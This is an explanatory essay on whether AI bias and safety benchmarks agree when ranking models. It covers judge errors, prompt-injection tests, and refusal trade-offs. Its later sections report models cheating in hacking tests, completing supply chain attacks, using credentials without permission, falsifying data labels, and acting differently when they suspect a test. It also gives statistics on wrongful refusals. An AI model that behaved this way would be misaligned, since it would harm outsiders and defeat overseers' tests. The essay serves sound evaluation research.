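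| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |

Guey and colleagues report that all eight tools detect bias, but their measure would be above zero even if the scores were pure noise, because it averages the size of each model's bias and ignores its direction. In a stricter check that resampled the questions at random, the average direction stayed the same at least 95% of the time for five of the tools (all but the three near zero). This is good evidence that the models treat men and women differently.

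They then ranked the models by the size of their bias. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between job candidates, which left nine models. Kendall's W for the eight rankings was 0.07. Unrelated rankings rarely give a W of exactly zero, because

$$W = \frac{1+(m-1)\bar r}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of rankings and $\bar r$ is the average rank correlation between them. Eight unrelated rankings therefore have an average W of about 0.12, and W would have had to exceed 0.23 to be statistically significant. Random rankings agree at least as well as these did 83% of the time ($p = 0.83$). Mistral Large, for example, was the most biased model on Marked Personas and WinoBias and the least biased on Hiring.

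### Noise or different constructs

The models may be so alike that a few dozen questions can't separate them, or the tools may measure different things. To find out which, Guey and colleagues widened the range of abilities by adding six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab, and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. But the tools still didn't agree. With six tools, W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones ($p = 0.68$), while chance gives an average of 0.17. Only two of the six tools rated the weaker group as more biased than the frontier group.

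Guey and colleagues conclude that the tools probably measure different constructs, though they don't claim to have proved it. The control is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because noise limits how well two tools can agree even when they measure exactly the same thing. The highest correlation to expect between their scores is

$$\sqrt{r_1 r_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two reliabilities. For Hiring and WinoBias this is 0.56, but for BiasLab and OpinionQA it is 0.07. If all eight tools measured the same thing, their average correlation would be only about 0.10, and W would be about 0.21, still short of the 0.23 needed for significance. The same calculation for the six tools and 16 models also gives about 0.21, if the three tools with no reliability still had none. These are rough figures, since the reliabilities are very uncertain, but they suggest that the study could easily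 have missed a common ranking. Hiring and WinoBias, the two most reliable tools, might have settled the matter, but Guey and colleagues did not run them on the weaker models.

The average scores are better evidence that the tools measure different things. All ten models scored above zero on Marked Personas and below zero on BiasLab. The models mostly follow stereotypes in what they write or assume by default, but lean toward women when they have to pick a candidate or take a side. However, tools with different average scores can still rank the models in the same order.

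The averages also suggest a third explanation. If one model leans further toward women than another on every task, it will look less biased on Marked Personas, where the models lean toward men, and more biased on Hiring, where most of them lean toward women. Two tools could then rank the models identically by how far they lean toward women, but in opposite orders by the size of their bias. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern, with the smallest bias on Marked Personas and the third largest on Hiring, and Mistral Large shows the reverse.

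When Guey and colleagues ranked the models by the direction of their bias instead of its size, W rose from 0.07 to 0.21 ($p = 0.09$). Eight tools this noisy would produce about the same W if they all measured the same thing, although the match may be a coincidence. Guey and colleagues don't count this as agreement about bias, because the model that leans furthest toward women isn't the least biased. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants an unbiased model, but the tools may still have more in common than a W of 0.07 suggests.

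Longer tests would reduce the noise. To raise a tool's reliability from $r$ to $r^*$, evaluators need $k$ times as many questions, where

$$k = \frac{r^*(1-r)}{r(1-r^*)}.$$

To reach a reliability of 0.8, Hiring would need about 38 questions instead of 12, Marked Personas about 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. BiasLab is Guey and colleagues' own tool, and they wrote the Hiring test for this study. Leaving BiasLab out made almost no difference to the result (W = 0.08).

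### Age and social class

Guey and colleagues repeated the study for social class and age. On class, W was 0.10 for the six tools that distinguished between the models ($p = 0.82$), so there was again no sign of a common ranking. The models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of imaginary people mildly followed class stereotypes.

The tools did agree to some extent on age, with a W of 0.32 ($p = 0.012$). Only seven models had usable scores on every tool, partly because two models refused to choose between candidates by age. Guey and colleagues consider the result fragile because it is no longer significant when they leave out either of two pairs of tools. But neither exclusion follows their own rule, which is to drop tools whose scores hardly vary between models. The first exclusion removes BBQ, which separates the models well on age, and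 the second requires a higher cutoff than they used elsewhere. The age result is therefore modest evidence that bias audits can sometimes agree on a ranking.

### Safety tests for agents

Bias is only one part of safety. Agents that can send emails or run programs may also carry out harmful requests, break rules to reach a target, or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document, which is known as *prompt injection*. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four tests of these problems. Here are the unsafe results for six of them, where lower is safer:

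| Model | AgentHarm (harmful requests) | AgentDojo (prompt injection) | InjecAgent (prompt injection) | ODCV-Bench (breaking rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

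Grok 4.20 is the safest of the 12 models on AgentDojo and the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10 ($p = 0.94$). W measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the four tests' rankings agreed less than random rankings usually do.

One reason is that InjecAgent can't rank these models, since ten of the 11 scored 0%. The other is that AgentDojo's results are puzzling. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every prompt injection on InjecAgent but followed every one on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models being very capable and following all instructions, including the attacker's. They add that AgentDojo ranks models consistently across four of its simulated workplaces, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76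 to 0.92.

A scoring mistake that swapped success and failure would produce the same consistency. Nothing in the study proves that this happened, and Llama 4 Maverick's poor results on both prompt-injection tests are some evidence against it. But the conclusion that safety tests disagree depends heavily on the AgentDojo column. W, recalculated from the published scores and corrected for ties, is about 0.19, and reversing only the AgentDojo ranking raises it to about 0.56. It would be worth checking the AgentDojo scores before citing this study as proof of disagreement.

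*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior in records of other agents. The rankings differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent, and last at recognizing safe records as safe.

The study also shows that a small sample can easily mislead. Among the first seven models, AgentHarm and the ability to recognize safe records had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Among all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

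Two tests of the same behavior, AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, agreed. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and their correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but these tests still agreed much more than tests of different behaviors did.

The metric matters as well as the behavior. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines *recall* (the share of unsafe records that the model flags) and *precision* (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe). A model that called every record unsafe would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 would be

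$$\frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527+1} = 0.690.$$

Giving the same answer for every record earns a higher F1 than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The constant answer would score only 0.5 on a metric that averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records.

### Is there a common safety factor?

Wang and colleagues found no common factor behind the safety scores like the one behind capability scores, although 18 models are too few to rule one out. Models that scored higher on the two knowledge tests tended to complete more ordinary customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60), but do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44) and about the same at resisting disguised harmful requests (0.08).

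In a larger group of about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is well established. Which company made the model seemed to matter more. Among models with similar knowledge scores, differences between companies accounted for about a third of the remaining variation on the blackmail scenarios and more than half on the disguised requests. Differences in how companies train their models may explain much of this, but the study can't prove the cause.

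Rankings may agree better within one benchmark than between benchmarks. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models resisted attacks while using outside tools for five kinds of work. The overall *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's aim, ranged from 30% for Qwen3-235B to 48% for o4-mini.

Four models each had the lowest rate in at least one kind of work. GPT-4o was the most resistant model in web searches and the least resistant in browser automation. But the five rankings were fairly similar overall. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, is about 0.47 when calculated from the published rates, compared with an average of 0.20 for unrelated rankings.

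The type of threat made a larger difference. One type succeeded against all 13 models every time, while another succeeded in 13% of cases on average. Ten of the models resisted some types well and were very vulnerable to others. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many attacks of each type the designers included, much as the ranking of models A and B depended on the share of dangerous questions. About three quarters of the attacks in MCP-SafetyBench come from the outside tools. A company that uses only its own tools might care more about the other quarter.

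### Safe because they failed

A model can also score well on a safety test because it can't use tools well enough to cause harm. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first. In MCP-SafetyBench, models that completed more tasks were more vulnerable to attacks, with a correlation of 0.57.

The problem is worse for very small models. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 models with at most 4 billion parameters on five safety and bias benchmarks. The rankings varied between benchmarks, and on one, the two smallest versions of GPT-2 did better than the larger ones. On the safety benchmarks, a safe response scores 1, an ambiguous one 0.5, and a harmful one 0. Ambiguous responses, which include gibberish and irrelevant answers, were the most common kind across the benchmarks.

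Suppose two small models each respond to 100 harmful requests. The first refuses 50 and complies with 50. The second refuses 20, complies with 5, and writes nonsense in the other 75 cases.

| How to count ambiguous responses | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 50% | 57.5% |
| No points | 50% | 20% |
| Leave them out | 50% | 80% |

The second model wins under the usual rule, and wins easily if the ambiguous responses don't count at all, but it loses badly if only clear refusals earn credit. Shaik and colleagues found that real rankings also changed significantly between reasonable ways of treating ambiguous responses. The second model avoids harmful answers because it doesn't understand the requests, so it could become less safe if it improved enough to understand them. Shaik and colleagues' results therefore raise doubts about scores for very small models, but are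 less relevant to frontier models, which seldom write gibberish.

### One try or a hundred

Testers often compare models by their attack success rates on harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make such a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and *measurement validity* means that they measure those quantities accurately.

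One way to violate the first condition is to give attackers a different number of tries. If one try at a request succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose every request has a 2% chance of success against one system, while another system always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest.

| Tries per request | First system | Second system |
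|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |

The first system is safer if attackers get one or two tries, and the second is safer if they get three or more. A single-try rate depends only on the average chance of success, while a many-try rate also depends on how the chance varies across requests. The single-try rate matters more to a company worried about users coming across harmful answers by accident, and the many-try rate matters more to one worried about determined attackers.

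Comparing a single-try success rate with a many-try rate is a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from selecting the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. In their own tests on older Llama models, changing the text-generation settings usually left the single-try rate near 20% but greatly changed the rate over 49 tries.

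The test requests can also make a comparison invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that another team had used to test whether models break company policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers the harmless requests gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them.

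### Mistakes by the judge

Someone also has to decide whether each response is harmful. This is usually another AI model, known as the judge, and its mistakes can change the ranking. Let $\alpha$ be the share of a system's responses that really are harmful. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The flagged responses therefore consist of a share $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$ that are harmful and a share $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$ that are not, so the expected attack success rate is

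$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the responses from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge is right about 80% of them in both cases:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
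| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The systems are equally safe, but the second looks much worse because the judge flags its responses more readily. The same judge could even make the more dangerous system look safer. If 55% of the first system's responses and 45% of the second's were harmful, the judge would be expected to flag 49% and 57%, respectively.

A judge's mistakes can reverse the order of two systems only if its error rates differ between them. If both error rates are the same for the two systems, the expected gap between them is $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$, so the mistakes make the gap smaller but don't change the order, as long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. Real judges' error rates sometimes do differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of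 safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that AI judges favor their own responses.

Testers can correct for this if people check a sample of each system's responses and estimate the judge's two error rates. Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{attack success rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}},$$

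which is 50% for both systems in the table. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system, which published studies rarely do.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests under 12 sets of instructions that defined harm the same way but were worded differently. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording.

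The ranking changed much less. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings from two sets of instructions was 0.89, which means they differed on fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 wordings, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, tying once with GPT-4.1. Mostly, the models in between changed order. When Zhang also varied the judge among three models, tau fell to 0.74, which means the rankings differed on about two of the 15 pairs.

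Most of the variation came from requests about copyright, where the share of responses judged harmful changed by up to 39.6 points depending on how the judge's instructions were worded. For chemical and biological requests, the largest change was 4.3 points. A ranking that left out copyright would probably depend much less on those instructions, and many people who worry about dangerous AI would be happy to leave it out.

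Zhang's results are encouraging for identifying the safest and least safe models in a varied group. But no people checked the judge's decisions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the six models it judged. If a judge consistently misreads one model's style, or favors its own style, it may do so under all 12 wordings, making the rankings consistent but wrong.

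## Safety rankings under different definitions of safety and in real use

A chatbot that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Any safety ranking therefore depends on how much usefulness people would give up for safety. It also depends on whether "safer" refers to what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what still happens after its developer adds filters and monitoring.

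### Harmful answers against wrongful refusals

Suppose model X complies with 2% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones, while model Y complies with 5% and refuses 3%. If 1% of requests are harmful, a million requests lead to these mistakes:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 198,000 |
| Y | 500 | 29,700 |

X prevents 300 harmful answers at the price of 168,300 extra refusals, so it is better only if one harmful answer costs more than about 560 wrongful refusals. If $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, this break-even cost is

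$$\frac{0.17(1-h)}{0.03h}.$$

It falls to 51 if 10% of requests are harmful and rises to about 5,700 if 0.1% are. The same company might reasonably prefer X for questions about nerve agents and Y for questions about insults.

In 2024, the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones looked almost unavoidable. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on harmful requests and on about 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The rank correlation between models' refusal rates on the two sets was 0.89. Claude models had the highest refusal rates on both sets, while Mistral models accepted most requests in both.

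The scoring method explains part of this. The study counted refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, so a model that refuses a lot scores high on both, and a model that gives a harmless answer to a harmful request gets no credit. The study also chose its harmless requests partly because several leading models had refused them, so the refusal rates on them are much higher than users would see.

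When researchers count harmful content instead of missing refusals, the pattern can disappear. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found a correlation of −0.03 between wrongful refusals and harmful answers across 21 open-weight models, many of them small or fairly old. Here are five of them on the OR-Bench requests:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
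|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen does better than Llama and Airavata on both counts. No model does better on both than Qwen, DeepSeek or Falcon, but the choice among these three is still easy for most people. If 1% of requests are harmful and these rates hold in use, Qwen is best whenever a harmful answer is as bad as between about 2 and 5,400 wrongful refusals. The upper limit is uncertain because it depends on Qwen's 0.16% rate of harmful answers, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that two AI judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

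An overall refusal rate also doesn't show how refusals vary with the group a prompt mentions. In a test about hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

Newer models from different companies still face the trade-off. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test of requests about national security and public safety, no model both complied with fewer than 15% of harmful requests and refused fewer than 2% of harmless ones. Claude and GPT models complied with relatively few harmful requests, while DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral and Qwen models tended to comply with more and refuse less. The Korean model Solar Open complied with few harmful requests but refused about 19% of harmless ones, the most of any model.

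OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), however, reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI wrote and graded these tests itself, but the results suggest that better training can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety tests may mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) condensed models' results on capability benchmarks into a single score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability or the amount of computing power used in training:

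| Relation to capability | Areas of safety |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Alignment, truthfulness, overseeing other AI systems, resisting a fixed set of attacks |
| Weak | Bias, calibration, resisting attacks that adapt to the model |
| Negative | Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), risk of helping to make weapons |

A developer can improve its results in the first row just by training a larger model, and then advertise this as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* is named after this practice. Two safety tests can also rank models in the same order because both repeat the capability ranking, so their agreement is weak evidence that safety is a quality separate from capability.

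This objection may not matter to someone who uses the model, because a chatbot that makes fewer false claims due to having more knowledge is still more truthful. It matters more to someone who wants to judge a company's safety work or who averages the rows. More capable models do better on truthfulness but also have more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, so the weights given to each row can determine whether the most capable model ranks first or last.

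The share of benchmarks whose scores track capability depends on which benchmarks researchers include. Wang and colleagues also found unstable correlations among newer models, so it is risky to assume that a more capable model will be safer or less safe on a new test.

### Better behaved but more dangerous

Capability also affects how much damage a model does when it misbehaves. The expected harm per task is

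$$\text{attempts per task} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

Suppose an old model attempts something seriously harmful in 20 of every 100,000 tasks and succeeds in 2 of them. Its successor makes only 10 attempts but succeeds in 6. The successor is better behaved, but it causes harm three times as often. If it can also break into more important systems, the difference in harm is even larger.

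When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra redo the same coding tasks, Astra's work contained about half as many serious violations as Sol's. But Astra is much better at hacking. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate on the easiest group of real-world hacking challenges was 63%, compared with 14% for Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an even larger difference on its hardest simulated company network, which has no planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra took control of the network in all 11 runs it completed, while Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and a configuration error gave the Astra models more access than AISI intended.

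Multiplying these figures together would be a mistake, because most of the violations in the coding tasks were acts like using a password without permission, which takes little hacking skill. Still, a buyer who cares about everyday overreach has a reason to prefer Astra, while one who worries about the worst thing a model could do has a reason to prefer Sol.

### With and without safeguards

In September 2026 AISI published a comparison that ranks Astra below its predecessors. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which the model seemed to have accidental internet access, and recorded whether it carried out a *supply chain attack* (planting malicious code in software that other people use). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and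 none for GPT-5.5.

Several other tests rank Astra and Sol the other way round. The last four rows come from OpenAI's system card, which also includes results from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception:

| Misbehavior | Tester | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a supply chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacks a decoy to cheat on a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
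| Tries to get around a warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Causes unauthorized or harmful outcomes in office tasks | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifies data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

Astra scores best in four of the five rows, but counting rows is a poor way to decide which model is safer when the developer chose three of the tests. The first two rows are the most interesting because both concern a model leaving its assigned target during a hacking exercise. AISI's figure, unlike the other, counts only completed attacks, so a less capable model that was just as likely to attempt them would look safer.

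Instructions also affect how safely a model behaves. In earlier AISI runs, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 cases when the rules didn't mention internet access. After AISI ruled it out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Whether Astra is also less safe than Sol under clear rules depends on how far Sol's rate would fall.

Astra also often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated that as approval. A person who refused these requests might prevent many of Astra's attacks, but would have no requests from Sol to refuse.

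AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber classifiers switched off. These filters are designed to block this kind of activity, so the comparison describes the models rather than the products that customers use. The order could reverse with the filters on. If, for example, they let through 1% of Astra's attacks and 10% of Sol's, attacks would succeed in 0.29% of runs with Astra and 0.63% with Sol. Astra would be safer whenever the share of its attacks that got through was less than about a fifth of the share for Sol. AISI's figures are most relevant to people who need to know what happens if the filters fail or somebody removes them.

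OpenAI measured the effect of a simpler safeguard in its office tasks. It gave the models a policy that tells them when to stop and ask the user for approval:

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |

Sol and Luna swap ranks, but the differences between them are small enough that this may be chance. Astra's lead over Terra changes more, shrinking from 10.1 points to 2.7. Users get the policy by default, so a buyer who looked only at the first column would greatly overestimate the benefit of switching models.

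### Models that recognize a test

A safety test predicts behavior in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of these tests.

Suppose two models behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test:

| Model | Recognizes the test | Misbehaves otherwise | Measured rate |
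|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% of the time | 4% | 0.8% |
| Second | 20% of the time | 2% | 1.6% |

The first model misbehaves twice as often as the other in real use, even though it looks twice as safe in testing. Its behavior depends on whether it classifies the situation as a test, which makes this different from ordinary distribution shift.

Apollo Research found that in 41.1% of samples, Astra's reasoning included a mention of possibly being in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, both because of these mentions and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

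That caution is reasonable, but recognition would have to be far more common than this to explain the gap in falsified labels. If Astra behaved perfectly in half of the runs because it recognized the test, its falsification rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%. To match Sol, Astra would have to recognize the test in more than 99% of runs, mostly without mentioning it. This is possible, since a model's written reasoning doesn't have to include everything that affects its behavior. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information.

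Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted its flaws, so it may have attacked because it believed that no real system was at risk. If so, 29.2% overestimates how often it would attack elsewhere. However, a model that attacks only systems it believes are simulated could still attack a real one by mistake. AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

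Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, is skeptical for another reason. According to Transformer, he isn't encouraged that several specific kinds of misbehavior fell from a high rate in Sol to about zero in Astra. Training could have removed those habits without changing the tendency behind them. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on decoys like those in its test, though it did penalize cheating in other tasks. It built two of its other tests only after training had finished, and on one of these, which involved warnings, Astra still misbehaved in 19% of runs. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the behavior that training targeted, but it is far from complete.

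### Replaying real conversations

One way to make tests harder to recognize is to build them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes how this works:

1. Take recent conversations between users and existing models.
2. Remove the last response and have the new model write its own.
3. Grade the new responses and use the share that break the rules as a forecast of the share after release.

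Replaying conversations also avoids a problem with ordinary safety tests, whose designers choose situations where they already expect trouble. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at kinds of misbehavior whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. If that holds more widely, difficult prompts are barely better than chance at predicting which of two successive models will misbehave more often in use. However, these figures come from OpenAI's assessment of its own method.

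To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An AI monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehavior, compared with 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

The replay was not perfectly realistic, partly because another AI model had to simulate the tools. When a judge saw the original and Astra's replayed version side by side, it mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Excluding the tasks where either model did so hardly changed the result. Astra then had 57% fewer serious flags instead of 53%.

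Every task starts from a history that earlier models helped produce, so the method also can't show whether a new model would have avoided a risky situation or created one. OpenAI warns that its staff's coding tasks differ from what customers do.

Comparing companies this way is harder, because each company has only its own users' conversations and can't simply publish them. Public collections are a possible substitute, and OpenAI has tried the method with about 100,000 conversations that users chose to share through one of them, WildChat. But people may not share their more sensitive conversations, and AI use has changed since many of these took place.

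### Testing a rival's models

Companies can also test each other's models, which at least separates the tester from the developer. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which covered flattery, self-preservation and helping with misuse, among other things.

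Neither company came out clearly ahead when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that models trained to reason before answering, such as o3 and the Claude 4 models, resisted attempts to get around their rules, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

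This kind of evidence is valuable because a developer has less opportunity to tune its models to a rival's private tests than to its own. But the exercise used simulated settings with some outside safeguards disabled, so it has the same limits as AISI's comparison. Anthropic's team called the science of such tests "new and far from mature," according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

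### Counting incidents

Comparing models by real incidents avoids the problem of artificial tests, but incident counts alone don't show which model is safer without data on how much each was used. If one model causes 30 incidents in 3 billion conversations and another causes 10 in 100 million, the first has three times as many incidents but a tenth of the rate. Even rates can mislead if one model mostly writes emails while the other runs programs on company servers.

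Incident counts also depend on how much a company monitors and discloses. When OpenAI released Astra, it began monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools, so it may detect more incidents than before even if Astra behaves better than Sol.

Safety rankings based on incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes the model's release. A hazard is worth recording, but a total that combined it with actual break-ins would not measure harm.

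Even in a controlled setting, ranking models by their number of safety incidents can give a different order from ranking them by incident rate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents with live internet access took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events that AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved models from another company. These counts alone don't show which models were more likely to take unauthorized action, because one run can produce several events and the rate also depends on how many runs each model had.

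In a separate study, AISI measured how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports these rates:

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
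| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Sol are nearly equal here, although only Sol completed one of AISI's simulated supply chain attacks. Cheating on a test and attacking outsiders both break the rules, but a model's rate of one is apparently a poor predictor of its rate of the other.

### Acceptable instead of first

Evaluators can judge whether a model is acceptable without ranking it against others. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then needed safeguards against criminals using the model and against unauthorized actions by the model itself.

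A fixed threshold has the advantage that adding another model to the comparison can't change the verdict on the others, as it can under win rates. It also allows all the models to pass or all of them to fail, whereas a ranking always puts some model first, even if every candidate is too dangerous to release.

But the verdict still depends on where evaluators set the limits. For models X and Y, four pairs of limits give four different results:

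| Most harmful requests answered | Most harmless requests refused | Who passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25% | X |
| 6% | 10% | Y |
| 6% | 25% | Both |
| 3% | 10% | Neither |

Choosing the limits therefore involves much the same judgment as deciding how many wrongful refusals a harmful answer is worth.

Test conditions can also decide whether a model reaches a threshold. On AISI's hardest network, Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With a 24-hour limit, it would have failed at least half the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, had a median of 15.4 hours. AISI says that better software around the model, a larger budget or human help could improve the results, so passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has reached a threshold than failing is that it hasn't.

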